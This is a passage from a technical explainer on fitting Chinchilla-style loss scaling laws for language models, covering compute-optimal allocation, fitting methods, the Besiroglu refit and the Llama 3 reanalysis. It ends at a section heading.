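# Fitting and comparing Chinchilla-style loss scaling laws across language-model families

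## What does a Chinchilla-style loss law say?

A scaling law for language models is a formula that relates the quality of a model's predictions to the resources spent on training it. The most widely used form, the Chinchilla-style law, estimates a model's average prediction error from its size and the amount of text it trained on. It is named after Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022 to test its own calculations. Developers can usually afford the largest training run only once, so they train a series of small models, fit the formula to the results, and estimate what a large model would achieve before paying for one.

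### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its parameters are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and training adjusts them step by step to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.

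The loss, L, measures prediction error. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6, and full certainty in the right token gives zero. The average over text the model did not train on is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that spread its probability evenly over Kaplan and colleagues' 50,257-token vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats, while a good large model has a loss near 2.

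Small differences in loss add up over a text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that lowering the loss per word by ΔL multiplies the probability a model assigns to an n-word text by e^(nΔL). The same holds for tokens, so lowering the loss by 0.01 nats per token makes a 1,000-token passage about 22,000 times as probable.

Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning additions or multiplications, in the whole training run. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it from the structure of the transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. This estimate leaves out some operations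 whose number grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, which were a small share of the total for the models they studied.

### The formula and its three terms

The law itself is a sum:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) base the three terms on a standard decomposition of prediction error. E is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every next token. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss of the best possible model with N parameters, which does worse than the ideal predictor because it is finite. B/D^β is the further loss of a real model, which has taken a limited number of training steps on a limited sample of text.

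The loss can always be split into these three gaps. The law adds the assumption that the second gap depends only on N, the third depends only on D, and each shrinks as a power law. Multiplying the input of a power law by a given factor always changes the output by a fixed factor, so doubling N multiplies the size term by 2^(−α). The exponents α and β set how fast the two terms shrink, and the coefficients A and B set their scale. E is the irreducible loss, or floor, and the rest is the reducible loss. A fitted E need not equal the true unpredictability of text.

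### Where the law came from

In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) had already fitted image classifiers and small language models with a formula whose core was two power laws plus a constant. A few months later, Kaplan and colleagues reported power laws for transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their model size N excluded the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors. When only model size limited performance, loss fell as N^(−0.076), so doubling model size multiplied the loss by 0.95. When only the amount of data D limited it, loss fell as D^(−0.095). Their formulas had no constant term, though they noted that the curves must flatten out before the loss reaches zero.

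In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that loss on images, video and mathematical problems follows a power law plus a constant. They called the power-law term the reducible loss and the constant the irreducible loss. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data, the average unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. They interpreted the reducible loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones. Both interpretations assume that an infinitely large transformer could match the data exactly. They could not find a meaningful value of the constant for language, even with results from the largest models of the time.

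Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the additive law to the final losses and obtained a floor for language as well. They used training loss, which could stand in for the loss on unseen text because each model saw only part of the corpus. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) credit Rosenfeld's group with the form and Hoffmann's with making it popular.

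### Dividing a compute budget between size and data

Hoffmann's group wanted to know how large a model to train when the compute budget is fixed. A larger model costs more per token, so it must make do with fewer tokens. The law turns this into a short exercise in calculus. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

The size term falls as N grows and the data term rises. The loss has a single lowest point, where the derivative is zero:

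−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying through by N and putting D back gives the condition for the best split:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

A model that is one per cent larger lowers the size term by about α per cent of itself. The matching one per cent cut in tokens raises the data term by about β per cent of itself. At the optimum the gain and the loss cancel. E has dropped out altogether, so the floor has no influence on how to divide the budget. Solving for the two quantities gives

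N_opt = G·(C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^b

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β)).

The data exponent β is in the numerator of a, the exponent for model size, because when the data term falls quickly, a modest increase in tokens keeps it in balance with the model-size term, and more of the new compute can go into the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same apparent contradiction in the results of Kaplan's group, who found a larger exponent for data than for model size but still advised using most new compute to increase model size.

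When α and β are equal, a and b are both one half, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) identifies the near-equality of α and β as the key empirical finding of the Chinchilla work. Kaplan's group had estimated a at 0.73 and b at 0.27, so with ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.50 and 0.49 using two methods that do not rely on the additive law, and at 0.46 using the law itself, though later work disputes the 0.46 estimate. Their results imply that ten times the compute calls for roughly three times the parameters and three times the tokens.

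DeepMind tested the advice against Gopher, its earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. It used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, over 7 points more than Gopher.

### A worked example: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens

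Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the law to 240 of Hoffmann's runs, which they reconstructed from a published graph. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. A and B mean little without their exponents. With these values, the size term equals one nat for a model of about 52 million parameters, and the data term equals one nat at about 1.2 billion tokens.

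For a model of Chinchilla's size and token count the sum runs:

- size term: 482.01/(7×10^10)^0.3478 ≈ 0.08
- data term: 2085.43/(1.4×10^12)^0.3658 ≈ 0.08
- loss: 1.8172 plus the two terms ≈ 1.97 nats

The floor makes up 92 per cent of the total loss. The table shows how the predicted loss changes when N, D or both double. Its last row applies the same five constants to a model with Gopher's size and token count.

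| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9×10^23 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.2×10^24 | 0.0640 | 0.0752 | 1.9564 |
| 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1.2×10^24 | 0.0815 | 0.0583 | 1.9570 |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 2.4×10^24 | 0.0640 | 0.0583 | 1.9396 |
| 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0×10^23 | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |

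Doubling the model removes 21 per cent of the size term, and doubling the data removes 22 per cent of the data term. Either step doubles the compute and lowers the loss by about 0.017 nats, less than one per cent. Doing both takes four times the compute and lowers the loss by 0.034 nats. Even this small reduction makes a 1,000-token passage several hundred trillion times more probable. The model with Gopher's proportions has the smallest size term in the table, but it was trained on so little text that its data term more than cancels the advantage.

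Neither model size nor training data can fully replace the other. With N fixed at 70 billion, the loss cannot fall below E plus the size term, or 1.90 nats, however many tokens the model is trained on. To reach 1.95 nats, the same model would need about 4 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as Chinchilla was trained on.

The refitted exponents give a = 0.513 and b = 0.487. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the formula for the optimum gives about 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The model DeepMind trained was close to this optimum, and the ratio is close to the common rule of thumb of 20. A thousandfold increase in compute would lower the ratio by only about 16 per cent. When compute is split optimally between parameters and tokens, the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), a relation that Lourie and colleagues also derive. The refitted values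 make the exponent −0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss.

The optimum accounts only for training compute. A smaller model takes less compute to run, which can justify training it on far more text than the optimum. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, more than 800 per parameter.

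### Model families, and why anyone compares them

The five numbers describe a series of models and how they were built and trained. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) defines a scaled model family as a set of models that differ only in their numbers of parameters and training tokens. The models share an architecture and training text, and they should also share a tokenizer and an optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters. Changing any of these creates a different family with its own five numbers.

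The most direct reason to compare two families is to choose between architectures. Merrill and colleagues did this for Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, which replaces three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent layers that carry a running summary of the text. Training one small model of each kind shows which is better at that size, but not whether the lead will last at larger scales. If the two families' loss laws differ only in B, the better family needs a fixed fraction of the other's tokens to reach the same loss at the same model size, at every scale. If the exponents differ, the advantage grows or shrinks with scale, and the ranking may reverse.

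The size of such a saving depends on the exponent as well as the coefficient. Merrill and colleagues write that cutting A or B by a factor of k, with E fixed, allows a k-fold reduction in resources. Under the formula, this is true only if the exponent is 1. Cutting B by a factor of k reduces the tokens needed for the same loss by a factor of k^(1/β). At β = 0.3658, halving B reduces them more than sixfold. Small differences between fitted coefficients can therefore mean large differences in the resources needed.

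A developer who has settled on an architecture can use its law to plan the run. The exponents and coefficients determine the best N and D for the budget. Because these exponents and coefficients may differ from those of the previous family, a ratio of tokens to parameters that suited the old recipe may waste compute under the new one. Reaching a target loss L with a model of size N requires (B/(L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β) tokens, so the developer can also check whether they have enough text.

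Forecasters also use such comparisons to estimate how much of AI's progress comes from better methods and how much from more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before them. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times to reach a lower one. The researchers attribute the widening gap to the two architectures' different scaling exponents, which set how fast loss falls with compute. If they are right, a figure for how much more efficient transformers are is meaningful only at a stated scale. However, their largest transformer had only about 29 million parameters, so their figures for modern training runs rely on extrapolating the fitted curves a long way.

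## How are the five numbers estimated from training runs?

Researchers estimate the law from finished training runs, each with a known model size, token count and loss. Hoffmann and colleagues analysed their runs in three ways. Two estimate only the best split of a compute budget between model size and training tokens. The third fits the additive law directly and estimates all five numbers, so it is needed to compare the floors, coefficients and exponents of two families.

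### Training curves, IsoFLOP curves and the direct fit

For the training-curve method, Hoffmann's group chose fixed model sizes from 70 million to 10 billion parameters and trained each one four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. They needed separate runs because they lowered the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters, tenfold over each run. Partway through a long run the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than in a run planned to end at that point. The researchers smoothed the loss curves and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. They then fitted power laws for how N and D in these lowest-loss runs grow with compute.

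For the IsoFLOP method, the Chinchilla team fixed nine compute budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOPs. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, and gave each model as many tokens as the budget allowed. Loss plotted against log N is U-shaped at each budget, so they fitted a parabola, took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget, and fitted a power law through the nine lowest points. The method needs only simple polynomial and straight-line fits. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, list DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among its users.

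The direct fit estimates L(N,D) from the final losses of both sets of runs together. For Gopher's compute budget, it gives an optimal model size of 40 billion parameters, compared with 67 billion from the training curves. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, close to the higher estimate.

### The direct fit, step by step

The input is a table with one row per training run, giving N, D and L. Hoffmann's table had over 400 rows, which is unusually many. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that most of those that reported how many data points they used fitted each law to fewer than 50.

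The next step is to rewrite the formula. E, A and B must be positive, since a negative A would mean that larger models do worse, but a search that adjusts them directly can step below zero. Hoffmann's group therefore searched over their logarithms. Any value of ln A, positive or negative, gives a positive A. The predicted log loss becomes

ln L(N,D) = ln[ exp(ln E) + exp(ln A − α ln N) + exp(ln B − β ln D) ]

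The right-hand side is a log-sum-exp, a function that standard software computes without numerical overflow. This form also brings the unknowns closer together in size. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, E, A and B range from 1.8 to 2,085, while their logarithms are 0.60, 6.18 and 7.64.

The fit then needs a measure of how badly a candidate law misses the data. For each run, the residual r is the predicted log loss minus the observed log loss, which is close to the relative error. The Huber penalty for that run is

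- r²/2 if |r| is at most δ
- δ(|r| − δ/2) if |r| is larger than δ

and the best law has the smallest total penalty over all runs. Hoffmann's group set δ = 0.001, which corresponds to an error of 0.1 per cent, or 0.0025 nats at a loss of 2.5. Chance alone produces differences of about this size. When they trained a model of 1.1 billion parameters on five random subsets of the data, the final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0026 nats.

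The Huber penalty grows linearly once the error exceeds δ, which limits the influence of outliers. Suppose one run misses the curve by 5 per cent and another by 0.1 per cent. Under squared error, the first run would count 2,500 times as much as the second, and the fit would shift towards it. Under the Huber penalty, it counts 99 times as much. A small change in the prediction changes the first run's penalty no more than it would change the penalty of a run whose error is exactly δ.

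The Huber penalty also treated many of Hoffmann's runs below about 10^21 FLOPs as outliers because they had larger residuals, so the fit depended more on the larger runs. Hoffmann's group gave this as a reason the direct fit recommended smaller models than the other two methods.

Researchers use different values for the threshold δ. For models trained on chemical data, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that 10^-3 worked best among values from 10^-2 to 10^-6. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, used 0.05, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used 0.1 and trimmed the runs with the worst residuals. At 0.05 or 0.1, a run whose loss the law mispredicts by one or two per cent still gets the full squared penalty. Hoffmann's group had found that a larger δ made the law follow the small runs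 too closely and predict large held-out runs poorly.

No formula gives the minimum, so a computer has to search for it. Hoffmann's group used L-BFGS, a general-purpose minimization algorithm. It starts from initial values for the five unknowns. At each step, it computes the slope of the total penalty with respect to each unknown, estimates the curvature from the slopes at recent steps, and uses both to choose the next values. It stops when further steps barely reduce the penalty.

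The search may stop at a local minimum, where the penalty is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest overall. The group therefore ran 4,500 searches, one from each point on a grid of five values of ln E from −1 to 1, six values each of ln A and ln B from 0 to 25, and five values each of α and β from 0 to 2. They kept the law with the lowest total penalty.

The starting points can change the fitted law. Li and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla runs recovered by Besiroglu's team. Starting only from the coefficients published in 2022 gave almost the same law as the published one. Starting from the full grid gave a law with a lower penalty. On models that Li and colleagues had trained themselves, the full grid produced the law that differed most from the published one.

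### Why the search is ill-conditioned

Quite different sets of numbers can fit the same runs almost equally well. In Besiroglu's refitted law, raising α by 0.01 and A by 23 per cent leaves the size term unchanged for a model with one billion parameters, raises it by about 0.02 nats for one with 100 million, and lowers it by 0.004 nats for one with 10 billion. Small changes in E and the data term can offset part of these differences. Videau's group singles out E as hard to estimate because changes in the other numbers easily compensate for changes in E.

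To measure how uneven the search problem is, Czech and colleagues generated noise-free losses from a hypothetical law with α = 0.465 and β = 0.155, using 15 models at each of five compute budgets. They then computed how sharply the sum of squared errors curves upwards in different directions around the true values. The ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest, called the condition number, is 1 for a round bowl and large for a long, narrow valley. Here it was about 3.5×10^11.

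The steep directions were mostly changes in α and β, and the two flattest were almost purely changes in A and B. A search of this kind quickly reaches the bottom of the valley, but the bottom is nearly flat, so the search may stop before A and B have converged. The search behind the 2022 Chinchilla fit did stop too early, because the team averaged the penalties over the runs instead of summing them.

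Much of the condition number comes from differences in scale, since A and B can be in the hundreds or thousands while α and β are fractions. Czech's figure applies to a search over A and B directly. Videau and colleagues note that searching over log A and log B instead removes much of this difference, but they still found that L-BFGS needed careful tuning of its starting points and restarts. CMA-ES, an optimizer that repeatedly generates candidate solutions and keeps the best, reached equally good fits without tuning.

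A grid of starting points also doesn't guarantee that the best fit it finds is close to the true minimum. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) gives an algorithm that does. It rewrites the law so that raising any of the five numbers can only raise the predicted losses. For any box of possible values, the predictions at the lowest and highest corners then bound every prediction inside it, which gives a lower bound on the penalty of any law in the box. If this bound is higher than the lowest penalty found so far, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats. It ends with a law that is provably within a chosen distance of the optimum.

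They used these bounds to test the usual method on four published sets of runs. With a grid of 3,125 starting points, the total penalty was 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. On the Llama 3 runs, a grid of 32 points happened to give a better law than the larger one.

The ambiguity remains even with better optimization. On synthetic data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two laws whose penalties were both within 1 per cent of the minimum. At 300 times the training range, their predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed 75-fold.

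### Variable projection

Czech and colleagues avoid the flat directions by taking E, A and B out of the search. Once α and β are fixed, N^(−α) and D^(−β) are known numbers for every run, and the law is linear in E, A and B. Linear least squares then gives the best values of these three exactly, without any search. The full procedure, known as variable projection, has six steps:

1. Lay out a grid of (α, β) pairs, for example 32 values of each.
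2. For one pair, compute N^(−α) and D^(−β) for every run.
3. Solve for the E, A and B that minimize S, the sum over all runs of (L − E − A·N^(−α) − B·D^(−β))². Record S for this pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the whole grid, and take the pair with the lowest S as the starting point.
5. Improve α and β with L-BFGS, solving again for E, A and B at every step, until S stops falling.
6. Report the final α and β together with the E, A and B from the last solution.

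L-BFGS needs the slope of S. If r is now the observed loss minus the predicted loss, the slope with respect to α is 2A times the sum of r·ln(N)·N^(−α) over all runs, and the slope with respect to β has the same form. The calculation can ignore how E, A and B change with α because they are already at their best values, where a tiny shift in them leaves S almost unchanged. A variant forces E, A and B to be non-negative and uses a search that needs no slopes.

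On the same noise-free data, the two-dimensional search had a condition number of about 11. It also allows a much finer grid, because 1,024 starting points cover 32 values of each exponent in two dimensions but only four values of each number in five dimensions.

With noise-free data, the benefit was negligible because a careful five-dimensional search also recovered the true values almost exactly. Czech's group then added noise and placed the simulated runs off-centre, as real runs often are. They fitted 9,216 simulated data sets with each method and recorded the largest error in the allocation exponent a.

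| Method | Largest error in a |
|---|---|
| Parabolas fitted to IsoFLOP curves | 716% |
| Direct fit from one random starting point | 296% |
| Direct fit to L with squared error, grid of starting points | 74% |
| Direct fit to ln L with log-sum-exp, grid of starting points | 44% |
| Variable projection | 34% |

Variable projection and the log-sum-exp fit had about the same typical error, but variable projection had fewer bad failures. A research team usually fits its law once, so it would have no way of noticing such a failure. The simulation somewhat favoured variable projection, because the noise was the kind for which squared error on L is the ideal measure.

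The main drawback is that the exact solution in step 3 works for squared errors on L but not for the Huber penalty on ln L. Squared error does not limit the influence of outliers, and Czech's group usually removed them before fitting real data. Mlodozeniec and Frei object that the faster search may require a worse objective. In their experience, which they call anecdotal, laws fitted to log residuals extrapolate better.

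The choice of fitting method affects the estimates on real data. For the recovered Chinchilla runs below 10^21 FLOPs, Czech and colleagues obtained a floor of 1.905 and a data exponent of 0.459 with variable projection. A Huber fit to the same runs with another group's software gave 1.827 and 0.408. The two floors differ by 0.08 nats, as much as the whole size term for a model with 70 billion parameters.

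### Why fitted parabolas miss the optimum

The parabola method has errors that remain even with perfect data. Let w = ln(N/N_opt), so that w is zero at the best model size for a given budget. Along an IsoFLOP curve the additive law becomes

L = E + P·e^(−αw) + Q·e^(βw)

where P and Q are the size term and the data term at the optimum, and αP = βQ. If α and β are equal, the curve is a mirror image of itself around w = 0, and a parabola fitted to evenly placed points has its minimum in the right place. If α is larger than β, the loss climbs faster on the side of the small models. The best-fitting parabola then has its minimum too far towards the large models, so the method recommends too many parameters and too few tokens. If β is larger, the error goes the other way.

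P and Q both shrink as the budget grows, but their ratio stays at β/α, so the curve keeps its shape. As long as the model sizes cover the same range around each optimum, the parabola's estimate of the best size is off by the same factor at every budget. A plot of best size against compute on logarithmic axes therefore has the right slope, which makes the estimates of a and b correct. But the line sits too high or too low, so every forecast made from it is off by a fixed percentage.

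Czech's group measured this error on noise-free data. With the published Chinchilla exponents (α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the forecast of the best token count at 10^24 FLOPs was 0.3 per cent too low when model sizes ranged from half to twice the optimum, and 5.1 per cent too low when they ranged from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. When α was three times β, the errors for the same two ranges were 1.7 and 23 per cent.

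Off-centre sampling causes a separate error. Researchers have to guess which model sizes to train because they do not know the optimum in advance. If the guess is off, the runs cover more of one side of the optimum than the other, and the fitted minimum moves towards the middle of the sampled range. This happens even when α and β are equal, because the true curve is not a parabola. If the guess is off by the same factor at every budget, a and b are again estimated correctly, but the forecasts are wrong. A wrong guess matters most when the range of model sizes is narrow, and unequal exponents matter most when it is wide, so no choice of range avoids both problems.

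The errors are larger when the sampling centres drift as the budget grows. In one simulation, the centre was correct at the smallest budget and three times too high at the largest. The fitted minima were then off by a factor that grew with the budget. This tilted the fitted line and gave wrong values of a and b, so forecasts got worse the further they extrapolated. When drift was combined with strongly unequal exponents, the error in the best token count at 10^24 FLOPs reached 35 per cent.

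Real experiments seem to have these problems. In the IsoFLOP plots published for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek, some curves have visibly more points on one side of the minimum, and the imbalance varies between compute budgets. Czech and colleagues judged this by eye and did not try to measure it.

The parabola method also uses data less efficiently than the direct fit, despite its reputation for efficiency. In simulations with equal exponents and perfect centring, where the parabolas have no bias, their estimates of b had about eight times the variance of the direct fit's.

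### The Llama 3 reanalysis

Meta used the parabola method in its scaling study for Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8×10^25 FLOPs to train. Czech and colleagues read the individual runs off a published graph, repeated the analysis, and got b = 0.5368, which matches Meta's reported 0.537.

They then fitted the additive law directly to the same points. Compared with this fit, the parabolas overestimated the best token count for the full budget by about 60 per cent. The best split could reach the same loss as the parabolas' split with 6.5 per cent less compute. This difference is small despite the large error in the token count because loss changes little near the best split.

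The 6.5 per cent figure assumes that the direct fit is correct, and it depends on extrapolating both fits to the full budget. Unequal exponents and a smooth drift in the sampling centres explain little of it. The group simulated an experiment from the fitted Llama 3 law, whose exponents are nearly equal, and let the sampling centres drift by a factor of three, but the waste was only 0.2 per cent. The placement and quality of the actual runs must account for most of the rest.

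Filtering the data supports this explanation. The researchers removed points too far to one side of a valley and dropped every compute budget whose curve was too flat to have a clear minimum. The parabolas and the direct fit then gave almost the same split. On the recovered Chinchilla runs, the same filters cut the estimated waste at Chinchilla's own compute budget from 37.9 to 12.5 per cent. A team that prefers parabolas can therefore avoid much of the error by choosing and checking its runs more carefully.

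### What papers leave out

Readers often cannot tell which of these choices were used to fit a published law. Of the 51 papers in Li's survey, 45 fitted a power law, but 23 did not describe how they fitted it. Many did not name the objective or the search algorithm. Only 19 provided analysis code, and only 17 provided the scores or saved models needed to repeat the fit. Most did not report any meaningful test of the law, such as one on larger models.

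To see how much the missing details matter, Li and colleagues refitted three collections of runs, changing one choice at a time. Switching between the Huber penalty on log loss, the ordinary Huber penalty, squared error and absolute error changed the laws somewhat less than other choices did, but the recommended token counts still varied widely. Many search algorithms agreed, but which ones did varied between datasets with no clear pattern. The survey includes a checklist for researchers to report their objective, algorithm, settings and starting points, which runs they used, and how they tested the result.

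## Why has one data set given different exponents and floors?

Several groups have fitted the additive law to the runs behind Chinchilla. Their estimates range from 1.69 to 1.91 nats for the floor and from 0.28 to 0.46 for the data exponent. Part of this spread comes from mistakes in the original fit, and the rest comes from defensible choices about which runs to include and how to penalize errors. Anyone who fits the law to another model family has to make the same choices.

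### The refit of the Chinchilla runs

Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the runs from a scatter plot in the 2022 paper. Each dot is a training run. Its position shows the model size and compute, and its colour shows the final loss. The file contained drawing instructions instead of pixels, so the team could read off the coordinates and colour of every dot. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs.

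The losses are the least precise part of the recovered data. The colour scale has 256 steps for losses between 2 and 5, so one step is about 0.36 per cent of the loss, or roughly 0.01 nats. That percentage is more than three times the error above which Hoffmann's Huber penalty treats a run as an outlier.

Five runs that used about 10^19 FLOPs and fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter were outliers. Some had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other runs with similar compute. Besiroglu's team could not explain these losses and left the five runs out of the main fit. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) also dropped the runs in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* and thought poor optimization was the likely cause.

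The team then repeated Hoffmann's procedure on the other 240 runs, with the same formula, Huber threshold and grid of starting points. For the published law, the table gives the more precise values that the team found in comments in the paper's source file.

| Number | Published law | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
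| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The team estimated the standard errors with a bootstrap. They drew 240 runs with replacement from the original 240, refitted the law, and repeated this 4,000 times to measure how much the fitted parameters varied. By these standard errors, the changes in E and β are far too large to be chance. The changes in A, B and α are not statistically significant, even though B rose fivefold.

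### Rounding and an early stop

Rounding was the first of two reasons the published law fitted the recovered runs badly. The 2022 paper printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this raises the data term by 13 per cent, or about 0.04 nats. That is some 15 times the chance variation that Hoffmann's group measured between repeated runs. Small changes in an exponent matter this much because the law applies it to numbers in the billions. Restoring the missing digits closed 87 per cent of the gap in log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, between the published law and the refit.

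The remaining gap arose because Hoffmann's group averaged the Huber penalties, which made the search stop too early. Averaging does not change which law fits best, but it makes every penalty hundreds of times smaller. The penalties were already tiny, since a run that misses the curve by 0.5 per cent contributes only 0.0000045 before averaging. Progress therefore fell below the search's fixed stopping tolerance while the fit could still improve. Borgeaud, one of the lead DeepMind researchers, confirmed this after Besiroglu's team published their first version.

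The early stop also explains why the published intervals were so narrow. Hoffmann's group also used a bootstrap, but each search stopped close to its starting values, so the bootstrap fits hardly differed from one another. The group reported that the allocation exponent a lay between 0.454 and 0.455. The refit gave a standard error of 0.018, so its 80 per cent interval is about 0.05 wide, 50 times the width of the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) independently decoded the Chinchilla data with automatic software and reproduced the correction to the interval.

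### From 70 tokens per parameter to 20

According to Besiroglu's team, the published law implies that about 70 tokens per parameter is best. The refit gives about 20, as do DeepMind's two other methods, so the three methods no longer conflict. Rounding also changes the computed optimum, which at Chinchilla's compute budget is 59 tokens per parameter with the precise published values and 93 with the rounded ones.

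For training runs of 10^26 FLOPs and above, the refit is still consistent with an optimal ratio of anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

Other researchers had already built on the published values. Besiroglu and colleagues list a study of how to balance the resources used to train a model against those used to run it, a study of carbon footprints, and a popular blog post about running out of training text. They also list several works by their own organization, Epoch AI, and suggest that many results that rely on these values may need revision.

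### Rival fits to the same runs

Correcting the mistakes did not produce a single agreed law. Czech and colleagues refitted the recovered runs to check their software for variable projection, which searches only over the two exponents. They used the 217 runs below 10^21 FLOPs and tried several objectives. The table compares their results with the earlier fits. Its last two columns, calculated from the fitted values, give the allocation exponent a and the loss each law predicts for a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

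| Fit | Runs | E | α | β | a | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | over 400 | 1.693 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.456 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, Huber | 240 | 1.817 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.513 | 1.97 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, Huber | 240 | 1.817 | 0.347 | 0.367 | 0.514 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, outliers kept | 245 | 1.89 | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.567 | 2.01 |
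| Czech and colleagues, squared error on L | 217 | 1.905 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.566 | 2.02 |
| Czech and colleagues, squared error on ln L | 217 | 1.893 | 0.352 | 0.443 | 0.557 | 2.01 |
| Czech and colleagues, Huber | 217 | 1.827 | 0.324 | 0.408 | 0.557 | 1.98 |

The differences among the fits by Czech's group came from the objective, not the software. When the group minimized squared error on L with three different programs, the results agreed to about three decimal places.

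The choice of runs matters about as much. Putting the five outliers back raised E by 0.07 and β by 0.09, even with the Huber penalty, and nearly tripled the standard error of β. (Besiroglu's appendix gives a as 0.512 for this fit, but a works out to 0.567 from the exponents printed beside it.) The outliers fall below Czech's compute limit, which may be why his group's squared-error fits resemble the fit that includes them.

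These shifts are two to four times the standard errors of the 240-run refit. A bootstrap measures only how the result depends on which runs were sampled, because it refits every resample with the same objective, rule for excluding runs and formula. Barkeshli's group also found that the fitted values depended on the range of runs they used, and they note that their confidence intervals don't include this. When they fitted each Chinchilla model size separately, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6.

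The fits also imply different optimal ratios of tokens to parameters. At Chinchilla's budget, the optimum is about 6 tokens per parameter under Czech's squared-error fit and 18 under Besiroglu's refit. Choosing the wrong ratio would raise the loss only slightly, however. Under Czech's law, Chinchilla's actual split is 0.003 nats worse than the best one.

The table leaves out A and B because Czech's group measured model size in millions of parameters and data in billions of tokens. In those units, their squared-error fit has A = 4.00 and B = 1.05, which are not comparable with 482 and 2,085. B is the value of the data term when D equals one unit. In the other fits, one unit is a single token, which is far outside the data, so a small change in β causes a large change in B. B is 411 in the published law and 12,530 in the fit with the outliers, but the data term at one billion tokens is 1.12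 nats in the first and 1.07 in the second.

### Why the floor and the exponents trade off

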